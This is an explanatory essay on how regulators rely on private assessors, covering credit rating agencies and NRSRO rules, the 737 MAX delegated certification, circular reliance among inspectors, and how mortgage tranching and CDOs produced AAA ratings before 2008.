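# Regulatory reliance on private assessors: credit ratings, delegated aircraft certification and AI evaluation

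## How a regulator comes to rely on a private assessor

Regulatory reliance means that a government body accepts a private party's judgment on safety or soundness instead of examining the matter itself. The private assessor may be a company that grades bonds, an engineer on an aircraft maker's payroll or a laboratory that tests software. The practice is common. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) compared audit schemes for organic food, children's toys and nursing homes, among others, and found that private parties did the checking in some and public inspectors did it in others. Such reliance preceded one disaster in the bond market and another in aviation, and both cases have an unusually full public record.

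Credit rating agencies are private companies that grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay, and US financial rules had relied on their grades since the 1930s. According to *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis*, a preliminary staff report of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the agency Moody's rated $4.7 trillion of residential mortgage-backed securities and $736 billion of collateralized debt obligations (CDOs) between 2000 and 2007. The mortgage-backed securities pay investors out of pools of home loans, and many of the CDOs held those securities. Mortgage defaults rose sharply from 2006, and mass downgrades followed. Coffee's *Ratings Reform* (2011) cites an estimate that 36% of all CDOs built on US asset-backed securities had defaulted by July 2008. The losses played a key part in the financial crisis.

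In March 2017 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified Boeing's 737 MAX, after Boeing's own employees had done part of the certification work on the FAA's behalf. Lion Air flight 610, a 737 MAX, crashed 13 minutes after takeoff in October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, also a 737 MAX, crashed six minutes after takeoff in March 2019, killing all 157 (JURIST, *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe*, 2020). Regulators grounded the aircraft, Boeing's best-selling jet, and the company lost billions of dollars.

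### Why regulators rely on outsiders

The basic argument for relying on a private assessor is that the regulator is less able to do the work itself. Partnoy (1999), in *The Siskel and Ebert of Financial Markets*, opposes the use of ratings in rules but quotes another legal scholar's argument that federal regulators are less well equipped than the rating agencies to analyse securities, so using the agencies' ratings saves public resources and gives issuers a simpler rule to follow. Coffee, a severe critic of the agencies, still doubts that a government body would rate debt much better.

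Staff numbers matter as much as skill. Raji and colleagues point out that US regulators lack the capacity to audit algorithms, and that a 2022 bill, the Algorithmic Accountability Act, called for 75 new posts at the Federal Trade Commission for that reason. In the meantime, they write, the Food and Drug Administration has largely deferred to companies' own benchmarks when it assesses medical devices that use AI. Private assessment is also faster, since a manufacturer that needs thousands of drawings signed will get them back sooner from an engineer on site than from a government office, and someone other than the taxpayer usually pays for it.

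These are decent reasons, but a regulator that relies on an assessor because it cannot do the work itself will also struggle to tell whether the assessor did the work well.

### Three forms of reliance

A regulator is least involved in the assessment when it relies on credit ratings. A rule might limit a fund to bonds with a high rating from an approved agency, which US law calls a nationally recognized statistical rating organization (NRSRO). The agency rates the bond for its own commercial reasons, and the regulator attaches legal consequences to the rating. The regulator doesn't have to examine any particular bond, and it exerts control mainly by deciding which agencies to approve.

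In aviation, the regulator delegates some of its own authority. Under the FAA's Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), a manufacturer sets up a unit of its own employees, who make findings on the FAA's behalf but are paid by the company. The FAA decides how much to delegate and is supposed to supervise the unit, so it is much more involved in the work than a financial regulator is in a credit rating.

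A government can also require or encourage a firm to undergo an outside audit. Raji and colleagues set out the usual vocabulary. A company conducts a first-party audit on its own products, a customer (or someone the customer hires) conducts a second-party audit, and an ostensibly independent body conducts a third-party audit, normally against a fixed standard. Facebook, for instance, engaged the non-profit Business for Social Responsibility to assess its effect on human rights in Myanmar in 2018. Some people would call a consultant whom the company hires a third party, while others would deny that the audit is external at all, since the company pays for it. Proposals to have outside evaluators test AI models are also proposals for outside audits, and the same ambiguity applies to them.

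### Circular reliance

Circular reliance is an arrangement in which each party checks less than it would alone because it believes another is checking. As a result, no one may examine the thing itself. The term does not cover parties that check little for other reasons.

A fund manager may assume that the regulator vetted the rating agency, while the regulator assumes that fund managers would abandon a careless agency and the agency assumes that the bank vetted the loans. Each may be reasoning sensibly from the information it has.

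Suppose, for example, that an inspector misses 10% of defects. If two equally good inspectors also examine every item independently, only 0.1% of defects get past all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). But if the second and third inspectors read only the first one's report, they cannot find anything it leaves out, so the three together still miss 10%. If the first inspector also relaxes because others follow, and her miss rate rises to 30%, the three together miss 30%, three times as many as one careful inspector working alone.

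Inspectors being less careful does comparatively little of the damage. Most of it comes from their reading each other's reports instead of looking for themselves. If three inspectors each miss 30% of problems but check independently, together they miss only 2.7%, compared with 10% for one careful inspector. The three do better than the careful inspector until each of them misses more than about 46% (the cube root of 0.1).

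A second inspector usually rechecks only some of the items. Suppose a relaxed first inspector misses 30% of defects, and a careful second inspector, who would miss 10%, re-examines a randomly chosen share *s* of the items and accepts the first report on the rest. Together they miss 0.3 × (1 − 0.9*s*). Re-examining a tenth of the items lowers the miss rate only to 27.3%, and *s* has to reach about 74% before the pair matches one careful inspector working alone. This calculation leaves out deterrence. An inspector who knows that someone will measure a tenth of her items again may never relax.

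The example rests on several assumptions:

- One inspector's finding is enough to stop the item, and false alarms cost nothing.
- A reader of the report learns only what is in it, and cannot tell from its style or gaps that the work was careless.
- The rise from 10% to 30% is invented for illustration.
- All defects are equally hard to find, and one inspector's misses have no connection with another's.

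The last is the most fragile. If each inspector misses 10% of defects, and half of those are invisible to anyone using the same method, three honest and independent inspections will still miss about 5%, fifty times the textbook figure of 0.1%.

Laboratory evidence partly supports this account. In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024), volunteers worked alone or in pairs, searching images for rare targets in a task modelled on reading mammograms. Second inspectors who could see the first inspector's marks searched for significantly less time than first inspectors did, but nobody reduced their effort when the marks were hidden. In both cases, pairs still found more targets than people working alone.

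In a related experiment, reported in *Lean back or lean in* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023), people checked circuit boards after a robot had correctly marked 94.8% of the defects. They found an average of 3.3 of the five defects the robot missed, while people who worked alone found 4.2. Both groups uncovered almost all of each board and said they had tried hard, so an audit of the hours they spent would not have revealed a problem.

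People look less closely after a trusted predecessor has checked. The experiments provide much weaker evidence that the first checker relaxes, and no evidence that a team does worse than one person. But they tested individuals who had an image in front of them, whereas an institution can decide not to look at all. Under ordinary working pressure, the second check also tends to become little more than a reading of the first. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review, cites observations from hospitals where nurses double-checked more than 90% of doses as required, but only about 1% of the checks were fully independent. The other checks did not significantly reduce errors.

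### Telling it apart from other failures

Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that extra guards at nuclear sites could increase the risks they were meant to reduce. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, summarises the reasons: a single fault can defeat several supposedly separate safeguards, people shirk when others share the task, and people take more risks once they feel protected. Norman's example of shirking is NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed, apparently because switches were installed upside down, after more than 100 people had reviewed it. He suspects that the number of reviewers was part of the problem. He may be right, but the number alone cannot establish this, because the reviewers might all have worked from the same wrong drawing. The crash would then be an example of a single fault defeating several safeguards.

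Four other explanations compete with circular reliance in every case.

Ordinary delegation is the harmless form of reliance, because one party knowingly leaves the assessment to another, and the other actually does it.

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. A captured regulator fails to check because it does not want to know what it would find, whether or not it trusts the work of others.

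Deception means that someone knows of the problem and hides it. The other checkers may then have done everything anyone could ask of them.

In a shared honest mistake, everyone checks and gets the same wrong answer, perhaps because they all use the same model of house prices. One rating agency offered this defence. HousingWire quoted it as regretting that, "like many others", it had not foreseen the speed and extent of the housing downturn.

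More than one of these explanations can be true at once. In the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020), the majority blamed the 737 MAX crashes on faulty technical assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of transparency by its management and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". Faulty assumptions suggest honest error, and a lack of transparency suggests concealment. Insufficient oversight could result from capture, a shortage of staff, or circular reliance, in which the FAA believed Boeing had the matter under control.

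The right remedy depends on which explanation holds, and the remedies sometimes conflict. Adding a checker that uses a different method is a good remedy for a shared mistake. But when each party is relying on the others to check, an extra checker gives everyone another reason to be less careful, and it would be better to tell one party that nobody else will check.

Each case therefore raises three questions. Who examined the loan file, the flight software or the AI model itself, rather than a document about it? What did each party believe the others had done? Who had the access, competence and freedom to contradict the result? Answers to the second question should come from records made at the time wherever possible, since after a disaster everyone has a motive to claim that they trusted somebody else.

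Mortgage ratings show that a lack of checking is not enough to establish circular reliance, in which each party assumes that another is checking. In a working-paper version of *Ratings Reform*, Coffee (2010) writes that factual verification of the loans largely disappeared after 2000, because the banks that arranged the deals stopped paying for it and the agencies did not insist on it. Coffee thinks the main motive was to suppress the warning signs that verification would have revealed. If so, at least one party did not believe that somebody else was checking.

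### Why anyone trusts the assessor

The first of two main theories is the gatekeeper theory. A gatekeeper is an intermediary whom others trust to withhold approval when it isn't deserved, because a bad approval would damage its reputation and lose it future business. But Partnoy points out that an assessor will do things that harm its reputation if the expected profit exceeds the expected loss. Trust is therefore reasonable where errors come to light quickly and customers can go elsewhere, and less so where bad approvals take years to surface. The theory has had successes, and even Partnoy concedes that some private raters, such as the magazine *Consumer Reports*, have stayed valuable for a long time without any government rule behind them. Coffee, who works within the theory, thinks the great lesson of 2008 may be how willing gatekeepers are to sacrifice their reputations.

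One constant strain on the pledge is that the party under assessment chooses and pays the assessor, an arrangement known as assessed-party-pays, or "issuer-pays" in credit ratings. Once a rating is public, anyone can use it free of charge, so few users will pay for it, and the issuer pays instead and passes the cost on. One reform that Coffee considers would have the issuer still pay but let somebody else choose the assessor. How far payment distorts judgment is disputed.

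Partnoy's regulatory-licence theory tries to explain why the rating agencies grew more prosperous while their ratings, in his view, grew less informative. He argues that once a rule requires an approval, the approval has value whether or not it is accurate. He illustrates this with an imaginary company that grades meat. At first, buyers heed its grades only because they are accurate, and a run of bad grades would ruin it. Then the government decrees that buyers may purchase only Grade A meat, and that only a few approved companies, including this one, may award the grade. Sellers now need the grade even if it is uninformative. The company's survival now depends mainly on government approval rather than its reputation with buyers, so it can pass meat full of fat and filler, and charge more for doing so, as long as it stays on the approved list.

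Those who see the rating agencies as failed gatekeepers want to reduce their conflicts of interest or expose them to lawsuits, while those who see ratings as a licence want to take them out of the rules. Coffee puts more weight on the conflicts. He observes that the agencies failed on mortgage securities and other structured products, but that similar problems did not appear in their ratings of ordinary corporate bonds, although rules relied on those ratings too. The licence theory alone does not easily explain this difference, because a licence may remove the penalty for bad work without giving an agency a reason to do it.

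Partnoy also argues that markets become "less vigilant" about the rating agencies' work once regulators write ratings into rules. Reliance becomes circular if investors relax because the regulator has endorsed the agencies, while the regulator counts on investors to punish a careless agency. The claim that vigilance fell needs historical evidence, and at that point in his argument Partnoy cites only an article in *The Economist*.

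## How bond ratings were written into financial rules, 1931–2006

US bank regulators first used bond ratings to relax a rule. In the summer of 1931 bond prices were falling fast, and a bank that had to value its bonds at market prices could become insolvent on paper. On 29 August the Comptroller of the Currency, the federal official who supervises nationally chartered banks, told his chief examiners to stop making banks write down certain bonds. *Understanding Rating Addiction* (Flandreau and Sławatyniec, 2013) reproduces the instruction, which covered federal, state and local government bonds, and any other bond that at least one of four named agencies had rated in its top four grades. Banks could carry these bonds at face value but had to value lower-rated bonds at market prices.

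### The bank rules of the 1930s

In February 1936 the Comptroller went further and banned banks from buying bonds that were "distinctly or predominantly speculative". He explained in a footnote that these terms could be found in "recognized rating manuals", the books in which the agencies then sold their grades to investors. If a bond's eligibility was in doubt, it needed support from at least two manuals. The economist Lawrence White, a long-standing critic of the ratings rules, sees this as the decisive step. He argues in *Credit Rating Agencies and the Financial Crisis* that bank regulators stopped using their own judgment about which bonds were safe and gave the agencies' judgment the force of law.

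Letters from the following weeks suggest a looser arrangement. The Federal Reserve's secretary circulated them to the regional reserve banks in *Interpretation of Comptroller's Regulation re Investment Securities* (Morrill, 1936). The New York reserve bank had asked whether the rating manuals were conclusive and, if so, how many grades counted as safe. It pointed out that sound new bonds often had no rating yet. The Cleveland reserve bank asked about specific grades, such as Moody's Baa, which Moody's defined as the point where speculative elements "begin distinctly to appear".

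The Comptroller, J. F. T. O'Connor, refused to name any eligible grade. Within five weeks of issuing the rule, he was worried that bankers would think they had done their duty once a bond fell into the right class, and that the agencies' judgment would replace their own. He wrote that the manuals were an aid, mainly for banks that could not investigate an issuer themselves, and that the absence of a rating was never conclusive. His concern was one half of circular reliance, in which the user stops checking.

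The Comptroller of the Currency's *Investment Securities Regulation*, reissued in June 1938, kept the ban on speculative bonds but dropped the reference to rating manuals. That year federal and state supervisors also agreed that examiners would value bonds "in the four highest grades and unrated securities of equivalent value" at cost rather than at market price. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) defended that wording thirty years later in its *Supplement to July 10, 1968, Statement Regarding Municipal Bond Ratings*, saying that a rating was "but one piece of evidence" and that the examiner alone was responsible for the appraisal. The rating agencies graded only the larger and better-known municipal borrowers, so the FDIC's manual taught examiners to study a town's debts, its tax revenue and the number of telephones installed there.

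On paper, then, regulators delegated less than White's summary implies, but practice may have been closer to his account. The FDIC was defending its own examiners, and according to one of the questions it was answering, only about 125 commercial banks had trained municipal bond analysts. A small bank without an analyst could buy a highly rated bond, or buy an unrated one and prove its quality to an examiner. Most would presumably have chosen the rated bond, whatever the Comptroller said about responsibility.

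### From insurers to the NRSRO

State insurance regulators also relied on ratings, requiring insurers to hold more capital against bonds that the agencies graded as riskier. White dates this to the 1930s and 1940s in one article and to the decades after 1936 in another. Federal pension regulators began using ratings in the 1970s. In 1989 the ban on speculative bonds was extended to savings institutions, which had to sell so many that the market for low-rated bonds slumped, according to the Mercatus Center's *A Brief History of Credit Rating Agencies*.

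None of the early rules defined a recognised rating agency. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, had to confront this gap in 1975, when it revised its net capital rule. The rule sets the minimum capital of broker-dealers, firms that trade securities for clients and for themselves. The SEC wanted broker-dealers with riskier bonds to hold more capital, and it chose ratings as the measure of risk. White points out in *A New Law for the Bond Rating Industry* that, without a definition, a bogus agency could have sold AAA grades to any company willing to pay, and a broker-dealer could have claimed that those grades counted.

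The SEC responded by creating the NRSRO status and accepting only NRSROs' ratings under the rule. It immediately admitted Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch. Bank and insurance regulators adopted the category in their own rules. In the early 1990s the SEC used it again, requiring money market funds, which invest savers' cash in short-term debt, to use NRSRO ratings when choosing what to buy.

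The SEC did not publish criteria for admission. An applicant could wait years for a "no-action letter", in which SEC staff promised not to recommend enforcement against brokers who used the applicant's ratings. The SEC admitted only four more agencies between 1975 and 2000, and mergers brought the total back to the original three. A few small agencies survived without the status by selling their opinions to investors, but a bank could not use those opinions to satisfy the rules.

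In 2005 the SEC proposed, but never finalized, a definition that required an NRSRO to be "generally accepted in the financial markets" as a source of credible ratings. White objected that the incumbents could pass this test most easily because they already had the status. Regulated institutions had to heed the incumbents' ratings even if they doubted them, so wide use no longer showed that users found the ratings accurate. He also complained that the SEC wanted to examine inputs, such as analysts' training, rather than how well an agency's ratings predicted defaults.

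The proposed test was circular because regulators would have taken the market's acceptance as a sign of quality, when their own rules had produced part of that acceptance. This does not show that anyone checked less as a result. Showing that would require evidence of what bond buyers and SEC staff did. The agencies told users to check for themselves. White pairs a federal regulation that barred savings associations from keeping corporate bonds below investment grade with S&P's standard disclaimer, which warned readers not to rely on its ratings "in making any investment decision".

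### What a AAA grade saved a bank

Capital is the part of a bank's funding that comes from its owners and absorbs losses first. It costs more than deposits or borrowing, so banks usually want to hold as little of it as the rules allow. Under the rules of this period, a bank multiplied each asset by a risk weight and held capital equal to 8% of the result.

In 1997 the US banking agencies proposed to let NRSRO ratings determine the capital that banks held against certain asset-backed securities, as Mondaq (2001) records. They announced the final version in the Federal Reserve's *Agencies Adopt Recourse, Direct Credit Substitutes and Residual Interests Final Rule* (2001). With a weight of 50% for ordinary home mortgages and 20% for mortgage securities with a top rating, a bank with $100 million to invest faced this choice:

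| Holding | Calculation | Capital needed |
|---|---|---|
| Mortgages held directly | $100m × 50% × 8% | $4m |
| AAA mortgage securities | $100m × 20% × 8% | $1.6m |

The Mercatus Center's history also gives requirements of 4% for mortgages and 1.6% for privately issued mortgage securities rated AA or better. The 1.6% requirement also applied to securities from Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two government-sponsored mortgage companies.

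The bank therefore saved $2.4 million of capital by holding the securities. Or it could use the original $4 million to support $250 million of AAA securities instead of $100 million of mortgages. Suppose the mortgages earned 1% a year after funding and other costs, which is $1 million, or a 25% return on $4 million of capital. To give the same return on $1.6 million of capital, $100 million of AAA securities would have to earn only $400,000, or 0.4%. The bank could therefore pay more for the securities, and accept a lower yield, without reducing its return on capital.

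The bank saved the $2.4 million even if it privately thought the securities were exactly as risky as the mortgages. It could not get the lower weight for a security that no NRSRO had graded, however good its own research. The saving is an example of what Partnoy calls a regulatory licence. Buyers want the rating for the lower weight it brings, as well as for any information it carries.

A separate US rule limited this incentive by setting minimum capital as a share of total assets, regardless of risk. A bank already at that minimum gained nothing from the lower weight. The 2001 rule limited the incentive further by requiring banks to hold a dollar of capital for each dollar of most "residual interests", according to Federal Financial Analytics' *Recourse and Residual Capital Rules*. These were typically the junior slices that a bank kept after selling a pool of loans. Suppose a bank sells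 $95 million of a $100 million mortgage pool to another bank as AAA securities and keeps an unrated $5 million slice that takes the first losses. The seller needs $5 million of capital and the buyer $1.52 million, for a total of $6.52 million, compared with the $4 million that the mortgages required before the sale.

In this simplified two-slice case, the banks together save capital only if more than about 97.6% of the pool gets the top grade, or if an investor not subject to bank capital rules, such as a hedge fund, takes the junior slice. The rule rewarded banks for buying highly rated securities and for passing the riskiest part of a pool to others. It also made the decision about how much of the pool deserved the top grade more important, because every $1 million that moved from the 4% requirement to the 1.6% requirement saved its holder $24,000 of capital and let the sponsor of the deal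 pay a lower rate of interest on it.

Basel II, an international agreement on bank capital published in 2004, extended this approach by using ratings in its standard method to set the weights for ordinary loans to companies and governments as well. Mennillo and Sinclair, in *A hard nut to crack*, note that the central bankers and supervisors behind the agreement justified this on the grounds that financial institutions already used ratings extensively. But in the United States, regulators had been encouraging or requiring that use for about seventy years.

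### The 2006 Act

The NRSRO system attracted little attention until the energy company Enron collapsed in late 2001. The agencies had kept Enron's debt at investment grade until five days before it filed for bankruptcy. Hearings and SEC studies followed, and in September 2006 President Bush signed the Credit Rating Agency Reform Act.

The Credit Rating Agency Reform Act of 2006 replaced the no-action letters with open registration. An agency could apply once it had issued ratings for three years. It had to submit statistics on the performance of its past ratings, describe its methods and conflicts of interest, and provide statements from at least ten institutional investors who had used its ratings. The SEC had 90 days to register the agency or begin proceedings to refuse. It could later revoke the registration if the agency broke the terms of its application.

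The Act barred the SEC and the states from regulating "the substance of credit ratings" or the procedures and methods behind them. SEC staff could read an agency's method and see from its statistics that earlier grades had turned out badly, but they could not order the agency to use a better method. Bank, insurance and broker rules still attached consequences to whatever grade the method produced.

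Mennillo and Sinclair, citing earlier research, attribute this clause to successful lobbying by the agencies. There were also good arguments for keeping the state out of the rating business. The agencies grade government debt, and a government with power over their methods might be tempted to use it. Official approval of a method might also have made investors trust the results more. European regulators considered similar powers after 2008, but according to one account cited by Mennillo and Sinclair, they were deeply sceptical of vetting the agencies' methods. These arguments are hard to reconcile with rules that gave ratings legal force, because a regulator that may not correct an assessor's method can still choose not to rely on the result.

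The agencies issued most of the mortgage ratings that preceded the 2008 crisis before the clause had any practical effect, so it cannot explain those ratings. The SEC's rules under the Act were not due until mid-2007. Before then, the SEC's main power over the agencies was to grant or withhold NRSRO status, and it had barely used that power.

### Licence, reputation or shared belief

Partnoy's licence theory, most of which White shares, fits the capital calculations well but explains less well where the agencies' authority came from. John Moody published the first bond ratings in 1909, and three rivals had joined him by 1924. All four sold their ratings to investors whom no regulator required to buy them.

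Flandreau and Sławatyniec add that judges were already relying on the agencies. They searched US court records from 1900 to 1940 and found that citations of the agencies' publications rose sharply in the 1920s. In a 1922 case, a trustee had bought bonds at about 98 that later fell to between 70 and 72, and the judge used the A rating in Moody's manual for 1914 to assess whether the purchase had been proper. They argue that the courts had given the agencies a "legal license" that regulators built on in the 1930s.

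This evidence is weaker than it appears. Many of the cases cited the manuals for facts, such as prices or earnings, and Poor's, the most cited agency until about 1920, published no ratings before 1916. A legal licence also still counts as a licence, because a trustee who can defend a bad purchase by pointing to an A grade wants that grade for much the same reason as a bank that can hold less capital because of it. The court cases do more to date Partnoy's mechanism earlier than to refute it.

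Regulators do not seem to have picked the agencies for their accuracy, either. Flandreau, Gaillard and Packer (2009), in *Ratings performance, regulation and the Great Depression*, examined ratings of foreign government bonds and concluded that superior forecasting could not explain why the agencies gained their official role. They put more weight on the fact that the agencies seemed to have fewer conflicts of interest than other financial firms. That impression was reasonable in the 1930s, when investors paid for ratings. By the early 1970s the agencies had begun charging issuers instead. White mentions several possible reasons, including cheap photocopying and a belated realisation that issuers needed ratings, but says the question is unsettled. The change removed one of the original grounds for trusting the three agencies before the SEC made them NRSROs in 1975.

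In Coffee's explanation, conflicts of interest can outweigh an agency's concern for its reputation, as they did with mortgage securities but not with ordinary corporate bonds. White (2012), in *The Credit Rating Agencies*, explains the difference. Thousands of companies issue bonds, so no single one matters much to an agency's revenue, and anyone can check a generous rating against the company's published accounts. Only a few dozen firms issued mortgage securities, the largest brought the agencies a great deal of business, and outsiders could not see the loan data.

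His point can be put as an inequality. An agency motivated only by profit will inflate a rating when

*g* > *p* × *L*

where *g* is the profit from keeping the client happy, *p* is the chance that users discover the inflation, and *L* is the future profit the agency would then lose. Corporate bonds combine a small *g* with a large *p*, and mortgage securities the reverse. The licence works on *L*, because customers who must use an NRSRO cannot easily leave. Suppose that *L* is $100 million. With a 50% chance of discovery, the agency resists any temptation worth less than $50 million, but with a 5% chance it gives in at anything above $5 million. If the licence halves *L*, those thresholds fall to $25 million and $2.5 million.

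On this reading, Coffee and Partnoy describe different terms of the same inequality. Conflicts of interest help explain why the failures clustered where they did, and the licence helps explain why the expected punishment was so weak. White and Partnoy disagree about the facts before 2000. White believes that for three decades after issuers began paying for ratings, concern for reputation kept the agencies honest about corporate and municipal bonds. He concedes that they were slow to spot trouble, at Enron for example, but says they had been slow since at least the 1920s. If he is right, the licence and issuer payment together were not enough to corrupt ratings. Partnoy, however, argued in 1999 that ratings had become less informative.

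Mennillo and Sinclair doubt that either rules or incentives are the fundamental issue. They argue that a rating is a judgment about an uncertain future, but that the agencies' authority rests on a shared belief that it is a measurement. Letter grades make the judgment look like data. Markets want a common judgment that everybody knows, and only a few suppliers can provide one, so a few large agencies naturally dominate. Ratings can also be self-fulfilling. A downgraded government may have to pay more to borrow, which makes default more likely.

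Agencies often rate governments without being paid by them, and researchers have found serious faults in those ratings too, including a bias in favour of the United States over European countries. This counts against blaming every failure on who pays. After the 2006 Act made it easier for agencies to become NRSROs, their number rose to ten, yet the three large agencies kept more than 90% of the global market. If official status had been the main source of their dominance, newcomers with the same status should have taken a larger share. White replies that the newcomers could not quickly overcome decades of protection, which is plausible, though he does not say how long they would need.

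The shared-belief explanation is harder to test than the other two because it does not predict which ratings will fail, and because a rule that requires every bank to use the same grades would itself tend to create a shared belief. The historical record supports a modest version of the licence theory, in which rules did not give the agencies their standing but made it harder for regulated buyers to act on their doubts. The theories differ most over what should happen when the rules stop requiring ratings. If Partnoy and White are right, demand for ratings should fall, whereas Mennillo and Sinclair would expect investors to keep using them. Congress set up something close to a test of these predictions in 2010.

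## The ratings of mortgage securities before the 2008 crisis

A subprime mortgage is a home loan to someone with a poor or short credit record. US subprime lending grew from $96.8 billion in 1996 to about $600 billion in 2006, when it made up 22% of all new mortgages, according to *The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2009). The government-sponsored mortgage companies could not package these loans into securities, so Wall Street banks did. In a typical deal, the rating agencies gave AAA ratings to 80% to 95% of the securities by value.

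Moody's alone gave its top grade to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission compared this with the six private US companies that held the same grade.

### Pooling and tranches

A bank moves a large number of mortgages into a separate legal entity, which issues bonds and pays the bondholders out of the borrowers' monthly payments. If all the bonds had an equal claim on that money, each would be about as risky as the average loan. The bank therefore divides the bonds into tranches that take losses in a fixed order. The junior tranche takes the first losses and earns the most interest, and the senior tranche loses nothing until the tranches below it are wiped out.

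Coval and colleagues explain the effect with two bonds. Each bond pays $1, or nothing if it defaults, and has a 10% chance of defaulting. An issuer pools them and sells two $1 slices. The junior slice fails if either bond defaults, and the senior slice fails only if both do. If the defaults are independent, the senior slice has a 1% chance of failing (10% × 10%). If the bonds always default together, it has a 10% chance of failing, so it is no safer than either bond.

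Most real cases lie in between. If *p* is each bond's chance of default and *ρ* the correlation between the two defaults, then

P(both default) = *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

which for *p* = 10% is 1% plus 9% times *ρ*.

| Correlation between defaults | Senior slice fails | Junior slice fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 19% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 17.2% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 14.5% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |

Each row adds up to 20%, because the pool loses 20 cents on average whether or not the bonds tend to default together. Tranching moves risk from the senior slice to the junior one without removing any. A bigger pool can put a larger share of the money in slices that are safer than the bonds behind them. With three independent bonds and three slices, the failure rates are 0.1%, 2.8% and 27.1%, so that share is two-thirds.

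The grade of a senior slice depends on whether the underlying assets will default at the same time, which an agency does not need to know about other companies when it grades one company's bonds. The top grades also leave very little room for error. If the 10% in the example is a ten-year probability, the senior slice would earn roughly AA on Fitch's historical default table with independent defaults, but between A− and BBB+ with a correlation of only 0.2.

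### Pooling the junior slices again

Banks could easily sell the AAA slices of a mortgage pool but had more trouble selling those rated BBB or A. *The CDO Machine*, a chapter of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's 2011 report, says they solved this by packaging those slices into CDOs, which they also sold in tranches. A Credit Suisse banker told an industry conference, "So we created the investor." CDOs eventually bought nearly all the BBB slices of mortgage securities. They also bought each other's lower slices. One typical CDO, which UBS underwrote, sold at least half of its bonds rated below AAA to other CDOs.

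The two-bond example, in which the junior slice fails 19% of the time, shows why this worked on paper. An issuer can put two such slices from separate pools into a new pool and tranche it again. The new senior slice fails only if both junior slices fail, with a probability of 19% × 19%, or 3.6%. It therefore appears safer than the original bonds, even though it is backed entirely by junior slices.

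Coval and colleagues also ran a more realistic simulation, with 40 pools of 100 bonds each. Every bond had a 5% chance of defaulting within five years, which corresponds to a rating just below investment grade. Bonds that defaulted repaid half their value. Defaults had a correlation of 0.2 within a pool and none between pools. In each pool, a junior slice took losses up to 6% of the pool's value, a middle slice took the next 6%, and a senior slice covered the remaining 88%.

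The senior slices received AAA ratings and the middle slices BBB−, the lowest investment grade. The economists then pooled the 40 middle slices and divided the pool in the same proportions. Everything above the bottom 6% of the second pool received a AAA rating. After the two rounds, nearly 94% of the original speculative bonds had become AAA securities.

They then recalculated the grades on the assumption that the original bonds were riskier than the 5% estimate.

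| Slice | 5% (as estimated) | 7.5% | 10% | 12.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First round, senior | AAA | AAA | A range | BBB range |
| First round, middle | BBB− | B range | CCC | CC |
| Second round, senior | AAA | AAA | AAA | B range |
| Second round, middle | AAA | BBB range | off the scale | off the scale |

With a true default rate of 10%, the middle slice of the second round lost half its expected payoff, while the senior slice of the first round lost 0.01%.

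The difference arises because the middle slices are thin. A slice that covers losses between 6% and 12% of a pool loses nothing if the pool loses 5% and everything if the pool loses 12%. If house prices fall across the whole country and every pool loses 12%, the first-round senior slices still lose nothing, but all 40 middle slices become worthless, and so does any security made from them, whatever its grade.

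The simulation favored CDOs by assuming that losses in one pool were independent of losses in another. In *Credit Rating Crisis* (2009), Benmelech and Dlugosz examined the holdings of CDOs of asset-backed securities. On average, 70% were residential mortgage or home-equity securities, and another 19% were slices of other CDOs backed by housing. About 75% of these CDOs consisted of mortgages made in 2005 and 2006. Buying hundreds of such slices gave little protection, because a national fall in house prices would affect borrowers from those two years in much the same way.

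Even an accurate AAA rating would have left out part of the risk, because a rating measures how likely a bond is to fail, or how much it is likely to lose, but not the economic conditions in which that would happen. A company can fail in a good year because of its own bad luck, but the senior slice of a large pool is likely to fail only in a severe slump, when its owner is least able to bear the loss. Coval and colleagues compare owning such a slice to selling insurance against an economic catastrophe. Investors thought these slices were a bargain because they yielded slightly more than AAA corporate bonds, but the extra yield was too small for the risk.

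### Who examined the loans

All of these calculations started from facts about borrowers that the lender supplied, such as income, debts and the value of the house. The Commission found that many lenders took borrowers' qualifications on faith. Executives at Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, recognised that many of its loans could have "catastrophic consequences", but the company kept making them. Lenders of this kind expected to sell their loans, and they don't appear to have been counting on someone later in the chain to catch the bad ones. The Commission concluded that nobody in the chain had enough of their own money at stake.

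Banks hired due-diligence firms, which did open loan files, to check loans before packaging them. The largest of these firms was Clayton Holdings. In the usual arrangement, according to Credit Slips' *They Really Did Know the Loans Were Bad…* (2010), a bank asked Clayton to examine about 10% of the loans and report whether they met the criteria for the pool. The bank could then replace a loan that failed or make an exception for it.

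Clayton examined about 911,000 loans between January 2006 and June 2007 and found that 255,802 of them, or 28%, did not meet the criteria. Banks waived more than 39% of these failures and put the loans, about 11% of all those examined, in the pools anyway. HousingWire's *Rating agencies disregarded mortgage quality risks, former Clayton exec says* reports testimony that only 54% of the loans met the advertised standards and calls the other 46% "bad loans". The gap between the 28% and the 46% is probably loans that missed a guideline but had some offsetting strength, such as a large deposit. The 28% is the safer figure for outright failures, but it counts breaches of guidelines rather than defaults, and many of these borrowers may have kept paying.

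The waivers made little difference to the quality of the pools. If 280 loans in a pool of 1,000 were defective, Clayton would find about 28 failures in a random sample of 100. If the bank waived 11 of these and removed the other 17, the pool would contain 263 defective loans out of 983, or about 27%. If the bank waived none, the figure would still be 26%, because most of the defective loans would be among the 900 that nobody had examined. (If banks sent Clayton the loans they most doubted, the unexamined loans would be better than this example assumes.) A 10% sample can show that a pool is bad, but removing the failures it finds barely improves the pool, so a bank that took the result seriously would have checked the remaining loans or refused the pool.

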